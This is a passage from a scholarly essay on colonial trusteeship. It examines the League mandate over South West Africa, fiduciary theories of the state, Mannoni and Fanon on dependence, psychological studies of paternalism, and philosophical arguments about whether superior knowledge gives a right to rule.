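The Covenant had no provision for removing a mandatory power. This mattered in South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa held under a mandate. In 1922 South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a Nama people who had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. South Africa kept the territory despite criticism from the League's commission.

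When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa argued that its obligations had ended. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the mandate continued and that South Africa had to report to the United Nations. South Africa refused and extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory.

The inhabitants of South West Africa, who were the beneficiaries of the trust, could not bring a case themselves, because only states can sue in the International Court of Justice. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa on their behalf in 1960. Six years later the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case against Ethiopia and Liberia. The Court held that the two countries had no legal right of their own to make South Africa perform its duties to the inhabitants.

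The UN General Assembly ended the mandate a few months later. South Africa objected that nobody had ever been given that power. In 1971 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa's presence was illegal and it must leave. The judges reasoned that a party to an agreement can end it for a serious breach even if the agreement has no clause allowing this. Burke had made a similar argument about the Company. But the opinion was advisory, and South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990, more than twenty-three years after the Assembly's vote.

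| Arrangement | Who can demand an account | Who can sue | Who can remove the trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | The beneficiary | The beneficiary, or an adult acting for a child | A court |
| East India Company, in Burke's plan | Parliament | Nobody on behalf of the people as a whole | Parliament |
| United States and the tribes | Congress, and a tribe where a specific law creates the duty | A tribe, on the same condition | Nobody except Congress |
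| Mandate over South West Africa | The League, then the United Nations | Nobody, after the 1966 judgment | The United Nations, but without the means to enforce it |

Apart from the tribes' limited right to sue, somebody other than the people holds every remedy in the three political cases.

### Every state as a fiduciary

The Canadian legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent thinks the idea of a trust is worth keeping. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), he argues that all state authority is fiduciary, including a democracy's authority over its own citizens. His argument, which draws on Kant, runs roughly as follows:

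1. People are free and equal, so no private person may impose rules on another.
2. Without common rules, the stronger party settles every dispute.
3. A public body must therefore make and enforce law for everybody.
4. This body has power that its subjects cannot exercise for themselves, so it may use that power only on their behalf.

The fourth step separates this theory from colonial trusteeship. Fox-Decent counts people as unable to exercise a power if either fact or law prevents them. A toddler can't manage an estate because she doesn't understand money, while a judge can't try the neighbour who stole her car, however well she knows the law, because nobody may be judge in their own case. The judge depends on the state without being immature, and so do the officials who run it.

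Fox-Decent uses Kant's account of parenthood as an example. Kant thought that parents owe their child a duty of care because they bring it into the world without its consent, and that the child is already a person whom they may not treat as property. For Fox-Decent, this shows that fiduciary power can arise without consent and still respect the person under it. Unlike defenders of empire, who used parenthood to justify having power, he uses it to argue for a limit on power.

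He and the American legal scholar Evan Criddle extended the theory to international law in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that international law entrusts each state with authority over its people, on conditions the state cannot waive. A government has no authority to enslave or torture anyone, because nobody could regard this as done on the victim's behalf. They also hold that a state must not treat people merely as instruments or subject them to *domination*, which is power they cannot check, even if the holder never abuses it.

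The theory therefore depends more on equality and a standing to complain than on actual consent. This makes it realistic, since hardly anyone has consented to their own government, but a foreign army that seized a country and governed it fairly could then claim that it too held power on the inhabitants' behalf. Criddle and Fox-Decent can answer that the army dominates the inhabitants unless they can hold it to account, and that international law gives peoples a right to self-determination. To be held to account, the army would have to accept courts and elections that could remove it, and an occupier that did so would not remain a colonial ruler for long.

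### Bain's objection

William Bain, a scholar of international relations, sees a more basic problem with trusteeship than weak enforcement. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), he traces the idea from Burke through the League of Nations to the international administrations that ran Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor after the wars of the 1990s. He argues that trusteeship always places a guardian above a ward, because the guardian decides what is good for the ward. Equals decide that for themselves, so even an honest, competent and generous trustee denies the ward's equality. In his view, decolonization rejected alien rule on principle, not only because the empires had governed badly.

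The legal scholar Antony Anghie adds, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), that the mandate system had its own form of control. Officials treated economic development as part of the inhabitants' welfare, which let them reorganize societies around exports and leave those societies dependent after independence. Better supervision would not have prevented this if the supervisors had the same idea of welfare.

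A fiduciary theorist can reply to Bain that many fiduciaries serve people of equal or higher standing. The trustees of a professor's pension fund, for example, have power over her money, and they owe her duties because she is their equal.

This reply refutes the claim that every trust treats someone as a child. But the professor chose her lawyer and can dismiss him, and she can sue her pension trustees. She also decides how to use her money once she receives it. Colonial trustees chose themselves or one another, and claimed the right to decide how a people should live. Fox-Decent and Criddle's own principles therefore count against colonial trusteeship, and they largely agree with Bain about it.

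East Timor is a harder case to judge. Its people voted for independence from Indonesia in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the country. The United Nations governed it until May 2002, when it became independent. Bain's objection still partly applies, because the administrator held almost complete power and the Timorese could not remove him. Many of them complained that they had little say in decisions. But they had already chosen independence, and the administration existed to carry out that choice. It could justify its rule by the burning of their public buildings, without claiming that they were immature.

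## What being treated as children does to the ruled and the rulers

Lawyers and diplomats applied the terms "ward" and "sacred trust" to whole peoples. In the colonies, officials, employers and policemen also treated individual adults as children, including in how they addressed them and what they let them wear. *Infantilization*, the treatment or portrayal of adults as children, humiliated people and may also have produced some of the dependent behaviour that defenders of empire cited as proof of immaturity.

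### Boys, fathers and permits

White employers in colonial Africa often called a male servant "boy", even if he was a grandfather. Mills and LeFrançois (2018), in *Child as Metaphor*, cite Nelson Mandela's account of South African prisons, where black African men had to wear shorts because the authorities considered them boys. Mandela was forty-five when he began his life sentence on Robben Island in 1964. Ahmed Kathrada, an Indian South African sentenced at the same trial, was thirty-four and got long trousers.

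Other rules gave adults the legal position of minors. Black South Africans needed a pass to stay in a town, and until the early 1960s shops could not legally sell them spirits. In French colonies, an administrator could jail an African "subject" without trial for offences such as disrespect, much as a headmaster might put a pupil in detention. Cecil Rhodes thought "the native" should be treated as a child and denied the vote.

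Officials often liked to think of themselves as fathers. In northern India, people with a request might address the British district officer as *ma-bap*, "mother and father". The phrase is poor evidence of what petitioners felt, since a farmer who wants his tax reduced has good reason to flatter the man who sets it.

Even adults acting as parents could look like children to their rulers. In 1949 officials in French Sudan, now Mali, asked for censorship of foreign films they thought were bad for the young, and officials in Senegal made a similar request. Mills and LeFrançois describe how these requests fed the colonial belief that Africans in general were too impressionable to go unsupervised.

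In 1899 the English writer Rudyard Kipling urged the United States to govern the Philippines, in a poem that called the inhabitants "half-devil and half-child". The Indian psychologist Ashis Nandy explains this combination in *The Intimate Enemy* (1983), arguing that colonial thinking divided Indians into the "childlike", who were innocent, loyal and willing to learn, and the "childish", who were ungrateful, violent and unwilling to learn. The British would educate the childlike and repress the childish. An Indian therefore could not show that he was an adult either by accepting instruction or by refusing it.

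### Mannoni's theory of dependence

Octave Mannoni, a French teacher and official who spent about twenty years in Madagascar, tried to explain the behaviour of its people, the Malagasy, towards Europeans. In *Prospero and Caliban* (1950), named after the master and slave in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, he argued that the Malagasy grow up depending on their parents and dead ancestors, and feel secure as long as they have someone above them. He thought many of them transferred this need to the Europeans.

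One of Mannoni's examples was his tennis coach, a young Malagasy man who had never asked him for anything. When the coach caught malaria, Mannoni got him quinine. Soon afterwards the coach began asking for small presents, starting with a pair of old tennis shoes. Mannoni concluded that the coach now felt he had found a protector. But a poorly paid man might also ask for shoes because his employer has turned out to be generous.

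Mannoni thought that only peoples who already felt this need could be colonized. Wherever Europeans had founded colonies of this type, he wrote, the inhabitants had unconsciously expected and even wanted them to come. He based this partly on legends about strangers who would arrive from the sea with wonderful gifts.

If he was right, premise 2 would gain only a little support, because someone can want a patron and still be able to run their own affairs. He also wrote that a Malagasy who felt abandoned would start to demand equality, and that every gain would make the remaining differences harder to bear. This made demands for equality look like a symptom of feeling abandoned, and a governor who believed it would see little point in concessions.

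Mannoni also criticized the colonizers. He thought many of them had fled from a world in which they had to respect other people, and that their urge to dominate was "infantile in origin". By his account, the rulers were childish too, and so poorly suited to be guardians. Chassler argues in *Reading Mannoni's Prospero and Caliban Before Reading Black Skin, White Masks* that *Prospero and Caliban* explains colonization more cogently than most of its critics suggest. That seems true of Mannoni's account of the colonizers, which even his best-known critic partly accepted.

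### Fanon's reply

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French Caribbean island of Martinique, calls Mannoni's analysis honest in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) but argues that it confuses cause and effect. Mannoni had reasoned that if an adult Malagasy develops an inferiority complex when isolated in a different environment, the germ of it was almost certainly latent from childhood. Fanon compares this to a doctor who blames a worker's varicose veins on weak vein walls and treats ten hours a day on his feet as a mere complication, a diagnosis that reduces what the employer's insurer has to pay.

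Some people do have weak veins, so the analogy doesn't settle the matter. To find out whether standing is to blame, the doctor would have to compare people who stand all day with people who don't. Fanon makes a similar comparison in discussing Mannoni's claim that people feel inferior about their colour only when they are a minority. He says that Martinique had 200 white people who considered themselves superior to 300,000 people of colour, which suggests that power matters more than numbers. He concludes that "it is the racist who creates his inferior."

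Fanon also has a simpler explanation for the Malagasy's welcome to Europeans, which Mannoni attributed to an unconscious wish for a master. Fanon sees it as courtesy. The Malagasy took in shipwrecked sailors and called foreigners *vazaha*, which he translates as "honourable stranger". The island's history supports Fanon. Queen Ranavalona I, who ruled most of Madagascar in the mid-nineteenth century, banned Christianity in 1835 and expelled nearly all the Europeans in 1857.

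Mannoni and Fanon also disagreed about seven dreams that Mannoni had collected from six children and an adult. In some, Senegalese soldiers or black men with rifles chase the dreamer, and in others a black bull does. Mannoni interpreted these figures psychoanalytically, as fathers and ancestral spirits. Fanon answered that the soldier's rifle was a real rifle, "model Lebel 1916". France had used Senegalese troops against a Malagasy revolt that began in 1947. Fanon put the dead at 80,000, a figure many historians now consider too high. He also printed court testimony from a prisoner whose head Senegalese policemen had forced into a bucket of dirty water.

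Fanon's explanation of the soldiers is much more convincing than Mannoni's, because children who hear about soldiers killing people may well dream about soldiers. His claim that the black bull also stands for the police torturers is less convincing, because a child in a cattle-raising country might simply be afraid of bulls.

Fanon's best argument, which doesn't depend on the dreams, is that Mannoni could only have observed dependence under French rule. France had annexed Madagascar in 1896, decades before Mannoni studied its people. Fanon says Mannoni therefore had no basis for conclusions about an earlier, purer form of dependence.

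Fanon exaggerates in the other direction when he writes that "the Malagasy has ceased to exist" since the French conquest. If the French had destroyed everything the Malagasy had been before, we could learn nothing about their descendants from Ranavalona's reign, and the revolt of 1947 would be hard to explain.

Fanon's own evidence came from patients, novels and personal experience, and he said he could not be objective. One black patient, who was having trouble in his career, dreamed of entering a room full of white men and finding that he was white too. Fanon wanted to help him recognize this wish, and also to change the society that had given it to him. A case like this shows how racism can make someone feel inferior, but not how many people feel that way. Fanon himself, earlier in the book, refuses to draw any general law about black men from Jean Veneuse, the unhappy hero of a novel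 by René Maran.

Fanon later treated people on both sides of Algeria's war of independence. *Fanon and Mannoni on Colonialism's Psychic Violence* (Lane, 2023) describes a French policeman who sought treatment for depression after torturing prisoners. At the hospital he met one of his victims, an Algerian left in a stupor by what the police had done to him. Torture injured both men, so the case doesn't show what milder paternalism does to a ruler.

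### What rulers suppressed in order to seem adult

Nandy argues that colonialism also damaged rulers who never tortured anyone. To be the adults in India, the British had to appear rational, manly and self-controlled, so they suppressed whatever they considered childish in themselves, including play, tenderness and doubt. In *Human Conditions*, a podcast discussion of the book, Mishra and Shatz (2024) describe Western ideas of masculinity and adulthood as tools of conquest.

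Nandy's main example is Kipling, who spent his first years in Bombay with Indian servants who adored him. When he was five, his parents left him with a foster family in Southsea, England, who bullied and humiliated him. In Nandy's reading, as de Castro summarizes it in *The self under domination*, Kipling might have sympathized with colonized Indians because he knew what it was like to be at the mercy of people who claimed to be improving him. Instead he sided with the strong and kept his tender memories of India for his fiction, where they did not affect his politics.

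This is a plausible reading of one man. De Castro treats Nandy's Kipling as partly a literary construct, although Nandy draws on autobiographical writings. Many English boys had miserable childhoods and never wrote in favour of empire. Even if British officials in India were unusually rigid, this may be because rigid men chose to go there, as Mannoni's theory would predict. A historian could test whether ruling changed them by comparing the letters of ordinary officials before and after they went to India with those of similar men who stayed at home.

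In Outlook India's *Our Only Colonial Thinker*, the historian Sanjay Subrahmanyam complains that Nandy's knowledge of colonial history is essentially limited to the British and the Bengali authors who lived under them. He mocks Nandy for claiming that India had no historians before colonial rule, when Abu'l Fazl had written a famous history of Akbar's reign. *Distant Thunder*, a reply in the same magazine, accuses Subrahmanyam of caricaturing Nandy and praises Nandy's account of Kipling's self-loathing and creativity. Even if Nandy is perceptive about Kipling, he may have too few cases to support a general theory of colonizers.

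On the Indian side, Nandy discusses Aurobindo Ghose, a revolutionary who later became a spiritual leader. His family wanted to keep him from all Indian influence, so they gave him an English governess, sent him to an English-run boarding school at five and took him to England at seven. He stayed for fourteen years and, in Nandy's account, left depressed, with a lasting sense that he was not quite real. By British standards his education was a success, since he had learned Latin, Greek and English literature. He then returned to India and joined the struggle to overthrow British rule, and the British jailed him while he awaited trial for sedition.

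Banerjea had answered the comparison with children by passing the rulers' own examination. Gandhi, in Nandy's account, questioned why being adult should rank above being childlike. Hiddleston explains in *Ashis Nandy's Postcolonialism* that Gandhi also reversed the colonial ranking of masculine over feminine, and treated courage as compatible with motherhood. His challenge shows that the word "childlike" mixes together separate traits, since a person can be playful, emotional and fond of myths and still be able to run a farm or a government. It doesn't refute premise 2, because people who cannot look after themselves need help however admirable they are.

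### Orwell's elephant

George Orwell was a British police officer in Burma in the 1920s. In his essay "Shooting an Elephant" (1936), a working elephant breaks loose and kills a man. By the time Orwell finds it, it is eating grass and looks no more dangerous than a cow. He is sure he should leave it alone, but about two thousand Burmese people have followed him and expect him to shoot it. He believes a white man in the East has to look resolute, so he shoots the elephant, but he does it badly and the animal dies slowly. He admits that he did it only to avoid looking a fool.

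In "Shooting an Elephant," Orwell writes of the colonial ruler that "he wears a mask, and his face grows to fit it." The essay describes a believable way for paternal rule to go wrong. The case for a guardian is that he judges better than his wards, but if his authority depends on never seeming unsure, he may have to ignore his own judgment to keep that authority. Biographers have not settled whether Orwell even shot an elephant, and one essay can't show how often officials acted against their own judgment.

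### Experiments on childlike stereotypes

Psychologists have tested whether people still make the old comparison. Loughnan and Haslam (2007), in *Animals and androids*, used a go/no-go association task, in which words appear briefly on a screen and participants press a key only if a word belongs to either of two chosen categories. People do better when the two categories seem to go together. Participants paired artists with animals, and businesspeople with machines, more easily than the other way round.

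Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010), in *Afterimages of savages*, used implicit methods to study attitudes to traditional peoples. Participants associated these peoples with animals and children more readily than they did people from modern industrial societies. They also credited traditional peoples with fewer of the attributes that people think separate humans from animals.

These results suggest that the colonial association has survived the end of the empires, but they don't show that the participants believed it or would act on it. Someone may link two ideas quickly just because books and films often pair them. People also link artists with animals, but hardly anyone proposes that others should run artists' lives for them. In 2019 the psychologist Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies of ways to change implicit associations, and found little evidence that changing the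 associations changed behaviour.

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Susan Fiske and colleagues asked Americans how society views various groups. Respondents said that elderly people, disabled people and housewives were seen as warm but not very competent. The researchers called the resulting attitude paternalistic prejudice and found that pity was its typical emotion.

Pity does not reliably lead to good care. In *The BIAS Map* (2007), Amy Cuddy, Fiske and Peter Glick reported two surveys with 616 participants and two experiments with 350. Participants expected people to help and protect groups they see as warm but incompetent, but also to exclude and neglect them. The studies mostly measured judgments about how people tend to behave rather than actual behavior. Native American account holders had experienced a similar combination of protection and neglect, since the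 guardian responsible for their money had lost track of it.

Fiske and colleagues also found that people usually see high-status groups as competent and low-status groups as incompetent. This could be because competent groups gain status. In 2009, Peter Caprariello, Cuddy and Fiske tested whether status itself affects how competent a group seems by describing an imaginary group of immigrants to participants. Those who read that the group had high status expected its members to be more competent than those who read that it had low status. Since the group did not exist, its real abilities could not have affected the answers. A conqueror who takes a people's offices and land lowers their status, and may then see them as less capable for that reason alone.

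### Whether paternal treatment produces dependence

Fanon thought colonial rule changed the colonized people themselves, so evidence that observers were biased is not enough to support his argument. Researchers cannot test his claim by experimenting on a country, but they have studied something similar in nursing homes, where staff have a great deal of control over adults.

In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents of a nursing home in Connecticut. The administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their rooms, and each chose a plant to look after. He told those on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and gave them plants that the nurses would water. Three weeks later, by the researchers' combined ratings, 93% of the first group had improved and 71% of the second had declined. The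 study was small, and because each floor received only one treatment, some other difference between the floors may have contributed to the results.

Kristine Williams and colleagues (2009) filmed staff caring for 20 residents with dementia to study how residents responded to *elderspeak*, a sing-song way of talking that resembles baby talk. Residents resisted care, for instance by pulling away or shouting, with a probability of 55% after elderspeak and 26% after normal adult speech. Some staff may have used elderspeak because a resident was already upset, so it may not explain the whole difference. But a nurse who attributes all the resistance to dementia will miss any part her own tone caused.

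These residents were old, often ill, and living in an institution, so the figures don't transfer to Madagascar or India. The studies only make it more believable that treating adults as incapable can make them act that way. Mill had expected a good despot to have the same effect on his subjects.

Because foreign rule may itself make a people dependent, observed dependence is weaker evidence for premise 2. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a people is immature. If 90% of immature peoples but only 10% of mature ones behave dependently under foreign rule, seeing such behaviour should raise his estimate to 90%. But if foreign rule makes 80% of mature peoples behave dependently, the same observation should raise his estimate only to about 53%. If foreign rule made every people behave dependently, he would learn nothing from the observation.

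This does not show that the people are mature. To judge whether they are, the official needs evidence that his own rule has not shaped, such as how they governed themselves before the conquest. For Madagascar, he could have looked at the kingdom that France overthrew, which had ministers, schools, treaties with foreign powers and, from 1881, a written code of 305 articles.

Fanon's view carries a risk for opponents of empire, because if colonial rule has left a people dependent, an official might say that they need a guardian now, whoever is to blame. Lois Murphy's fears for newly independent India came close to this. But people can resent their rulers, or even depend on them, and still be able to run their own affairs. If they do need help after the conquest, the conqueror may owe them money, teachers or doctors. Putting him in charge again would expose them to the treatment that, in Fanon's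 view, made them dependent.

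## Whether superior knowledge gives a right to rule

Premise 5 says that people who have the capacities for government may rule people who lack them. Philosophers call rule by those who know more *epistocracy*. A defender of empire may ask why, if a conquered people needs teachers and doctors, those who have the knowledge should not also be in charge. To test the premise fairly, suppose that a colony's rulers knew more than its inhabitants about medicine, engineering, law and trade, as many of them did on some of these subjects.

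### Plato's pilot and Locke's wise man

Plato made the best-known argument for epistocracy in *The Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Its main speaker, Socrates, describes a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than his crew but is slightly deaf, short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to steer, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain and take the ship's stores. One man has studied the seasons, the winds and the sky, but the sailors call him a useless star-gazer. The captain stands for the people, the sailors for politicians and the star-gazer for the philosopher.

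Plato compared the philosopher who should rule to a ship's pilot, but a pilot knows how to reach Corinth and doesn't decide that the passengers should go there. Plato could answer that his philosophers also know the right destination, because he thought they alone understood what goodness and justice are. His argument therefore needs rulers with moral knowledge, and being able to build a harbour doesn't give a colonial engineer that knowledge.

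Socrates also says that the pilot should not beg the sailors to let him command. Just as a sick man goes to the doctor, people who want to be governed should go to someone able to govern them. The East India Company did not wait for Indians to ask it to govern them. But *The Republic* is inconsistent about whether a ruler needs an invitation, since Socrates also suggests that the true pilot should steer whether or not the others like it.

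Locke took the opposite view, that talent earns respect but no authority. He argued in *Of Paternal Power* that however much a man owes to someone wise or to a benefactor, the debt gives neither of them a right to make laws for him. A king, for example, owes his mother honour, but she does not govern him. By the same reasoning, a people that owed an empire thanks for its hospitals would not have to obey it.

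Locke's conclusion follows from his belief that people are naturally equal in authority, which supporters of expert rule dispute. More recent philosophers have looked for reasons that these supporters would find harder to dismiss.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into parts. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post by the American philosopher Jason Brennan, sets them out as three tenets:

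1. **Truth:** some political questions have correct answers.
2. **Knowledge:** some people know more of these answers, or find them more reliably, than others.
3. **Authority:** their greater knowledge justifies giving them power over people who know less.

Estlund accepts that some political answers are better than others and that some people are better at judging them. Anyone who campaigns against an unjust law already believes the first claim, and most of us think some people's political judgment is terrible. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls this inference from knowledge to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*.

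Estlund points out that even a doctor, whose orders people follow because she knows more, gets her right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who correctly spots a stranger's hernia on a bus may not take him away and repair it without his consent.

Hardly anyone has consented to their own government, so consent alone cannot justify political authority. Estlund instead requires a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. Suppose that one religion is true and its clergy know what God wants. If knowledge gave authority, they would have the right to rule everybody who mistakenly doubted them. Estlund thinks some of these doubters should be able to block the clergy's claim even though they are wrong. But he gives no weight to a person's objection to a law if it rests on the belief that their own race has a right to rule others.

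In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applies this to the idea of giving graduates or economists extra votes. He argues that, given the history, doubts about their judgment would not be unreasonable, though he does not claim the doubts are correct. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish two such doubts. People may reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and even real experts may have biases they don't notice. Both apply to British India. An Indian in 1900 could accept that civil servants had passed a hard examination and still doubt that an almost entirely British service would fairly weigh a Bengali weaver's living against a Lancashire mill's profits.

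Estlund's requirement leaves open what "qualified" means. Estlund (2009) explains that he chose the word because it is blander and emptier than "reasonable". A defender of empire could therefore say that people in their nonage are not qualified, so their agreement isn't needed, just as parents don't need a four-year-old's agreement about bedtime. But then the defender is relying on premise 2, and premise 5 adds no support of its own.

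*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every form of rule by experts. Some philosophers also doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified from unqualified views.

Estlund thinks knowledge matters in government. If only fairness mattered, he says, a country could pass laws by tossing a coin, which gives everyone equal influence because no one has any. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury has made a mistake, partly because trials find the truth much more often than chance would. Likewise, a people's way of making decisions has to be better than random, but it need not be the most accurate available. In effect he requires threshold capacity, whereas a defender of empire who proves that a governor would decide better than a local assembly has shown only comparative superiority.

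### What a guardian would have to know

In *On Democracy*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) assumes for the sake of argument that would-be guardians care about everyone's interests equally and claim only to know better how to serve them. He agrees that people often do well to trust experts. But a patient who takes her doctor's advice has not given the doctor the power to decide whether she will be treated. Rulers, unlike doctors, can also imprison people who disobey them.

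Dahl also doubts that anyone could know enough to rule. Whether to keep a wilderness or let miners work in it depends partly on facts about jobs and trees, which experts can supply. It also depends on how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and experts can't settle that by knowing more about forestry.

In the lecture *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) tests the claim that superior knowledge gives a right to rule on the case of nuclear weapons, where technical knowledge is rare and mistakes could kill millions. American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did. Arms control became harder, and the Pentagon was soon suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile.

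He also uses a problem devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, and most people chose the first. But when the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, most people chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones. An epidemiologist is still the right person to estimate the 600 and the one-third, but she can't work out from her training how much risk to take with other people's lives, and the people at risk have at least as good a claim to decide.

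Dahl's other requirement for guardians is virtue. Plato himself thought that the most gifted minds become exceptionally bad when badly educated, so intelligence does not guarantee virtue. Dahl adds that people ruled by guardians have given up power permanently and can recover it only by revolution, whereas they can take back power delegated to a minister. No one has found a reliable way to select guardians, train them and dismiss those who fail. In the authoritarian states of the twentieth century, rulers claimed to be the true guardians of the common good, but their subordinates distorted the information they received. Dahl seems to treat the Republic of Venice as an exception, but thinks the conditions that made it possible no longer exist.

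This record justifies putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims to belong to a class of wise and honest guardians, though it cannot prove that no such class will ever exist. Dahl notes that we require an independent finding of incapacity, usually by a court, before someone else takes over an individual adult's affairs. When an empire declared a people unfit to govern itself, the finding was not independent, because the empire wanted to rule them.

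### Keeping power from the incompetent

Brennan defends epistocracy but agrees with Estlund that experts have no right to rule just because they know more. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she may not force a diet on him. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he proposes an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that is a reason to reduce their power over others. Similarly, people can take a drunk driver's keys to protect others on the road without having to give the car to the best driver.

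Bleeding Heart Libertarians lists several ways to tie political power to knowledge. A country could restrict the vote to people who show they are competent, or give educated people extra votes, as Mill wanted. It could choose voters by lottery and require them to prepare together before voting. A council of experts could veto laws. Or everyone could vote and take a quiz on basic political facts, and officials would weight the votes by score, perhaps correcting statistically for race, income and sex. Brennan thinks some version would probably outperform democracy, but he says the evidence is not yet good enough to be sure.

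His argument supports empire much less than it seems to. It requires judging people individually, so Banerjea and Dutt would have passed easily and many Englishmen would have failed. It also gives no reason why whoever replaces an incompetent ruler should be foreign. And if incompetence is a reason for losing power over others, British voters should have been among the first to lose it, because they chose the Parliament that governed India and most of them knew next to nothing about the country.

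Brennan's change of tenet doesn't solve a problem with his own proposals. If the government takes the vote from some people, those who keep it gain more power over them, and the excluded can still ask who made the others boss. Somebody also has to write the test, and Southern American states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. A quiz with statistical corrections would be harder to abuse this way, but only if the people making the corrections were honest.

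The French political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether the most capable individuals make the most capable government. According to Rost's summary of her view in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a group whose members think in different ways can reach better decisions by deliberating than individual experts can, however capable the experts are. For example, engineers with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point, while a farmer may notice that the engineers' canal will flood the only road to market.

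In *Democratic Reason* (2013) Landemore also draws on a calculation by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, which beats a single expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The calculation also doesn't apply to people who have all heard the same rumour, because they aren't judging independently. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that a theorem Landemore uses to show the value of diverse groups proves very little.

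Nobody has shown that the many are always wiser, but Landemore's argument still exposes an error in the usual case for empire. That case compares a highly educated governor with an average villager, whereas villagers who governed themselves would pool their knowledge and could hire an engineer for expertise they lacked.

### Authority as a service

A defender of tutelage would do better to rely on Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that authority is justified by the service it does for the people under it. On his *service conception*, someone has authority over a person in some matter if two conditions hold:

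1. **Normal justification:** she will act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority's directions than by working things out for herself.
2. **Independence:** in this matter, getting it right is more important than deciding for herself.

If both conditions hold, the direction replaces her own judgment. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me* that an authority's order replaces the reasons it was based on, so it is not weighed alongside them as one more reason. For instance, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose of arbitration if each then treats the ruling as another opinion.

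This account suits a defender of tutelage because it requires neither consent nor general agreement. It also fits parents. A toddler already has a good reason not to eat poisonous berries, and he is more likely to act on it if he obeys his father. Unlike Sepúlveda's ranking, the account gives grounds for condemning rulers who serve themselves, so a defender who relies on it is not simply excusing conquest.

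Himma rejects Raz's normal justification condition. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that it does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, he objects that a rational and expert dictator would satisfy it. Other critics think political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might create one. If these critics are right, a foreign governor lacks legitimate authority however much he knows. This section assumes for now that Raz's conditions are enough.

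Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts the idea of authority as a service and asks what experts would need in order to provide it. A person gains from obeying experts only if she can tell who they are, a condition Viehoff calls *identifiability*. Suppose a villager does the right thing 60% of the time by his own judgment, a real expert would direct him correctly 90% of the time, and an impostor never would. To gain from obeying, the villager must pick out the real expert more than two-thirds of the time (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6), so he must be better at recognizing experts than at answering the original question. Viehoff also requires *convergence*, meaning that most people must have reason to obey the same expert, because a government makes one set of laws for everybody.

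Neither condition assumes that people are equal. Viehoff says that even slaveholders would have to meet the first condition if they based their authority on expertise. His argument therefore applies to opponents who reject Locke's starting point.

### A health order

Suppose cholera breaks out in a colonial town and the governor orders everyone to boil their drinking water. The inhabitants already have strong reasons to avoid dying of cholera or infecting their neighbours. If the governor's doctors know that cholera spreads through water and most inhabitants do not, people will act on those reasons better by obeying. Hardly anyone loses much by letting someone else decide whether they should boil their water.

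The inhabitants can also check the advice to boil their water. Viehoff observes that someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Similarly, the inhabitants can compare the number of funerals in streets where people boil their water with the number in streets where they don't. Since nearly all of them want to live, they are likely to agree about whom to trust. Viehoff allows that a chief scientist might have authority of this kind over infection, at least where citizens have already imposed on themselves a duty to limit it.

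The order therefore passes the test, but it gives the governor very little authority. He may tell people what to do about water while the outbreak lasts, but he gains no say over their marriages, schools or taxes. An Indian bacteriologist who knew more than the governor's staff might have no duty to defer to them. The order also does not treat anyone as a child, since it applies equally to the British judge who lives by the river. Parliament likewise required English parents to have their babies vaccinated from 1853, without concluding that the English were unfit to govern themselves.

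When plague struck Poona, in western India, in 1897, the British official Walter Rand sent soldiers to search houses and remove the sick. The searches caused such anger that assassins shot him that June. Rand's doctors may well have known more about plague than the residents did, but they did not know enough to justify everything he ordered. The authorities blamed dirty houses and contact between people. In 1898 the French doctor Paul-Louis Simond proposed that rat fleas carried the disease, but other scientists took years to accept this.

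A country can also gain medical knowledge without being ruled by foreigners. In the late nineteenth century Japan hired several thousand foreign specialists, among them the German doctor Erwin Bälz, who taught medicine in Tokyo for more than twenty years. Dahl quotes an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and the Japanese government used these specialists' knowledge while keeping authority over them.

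### A constitution

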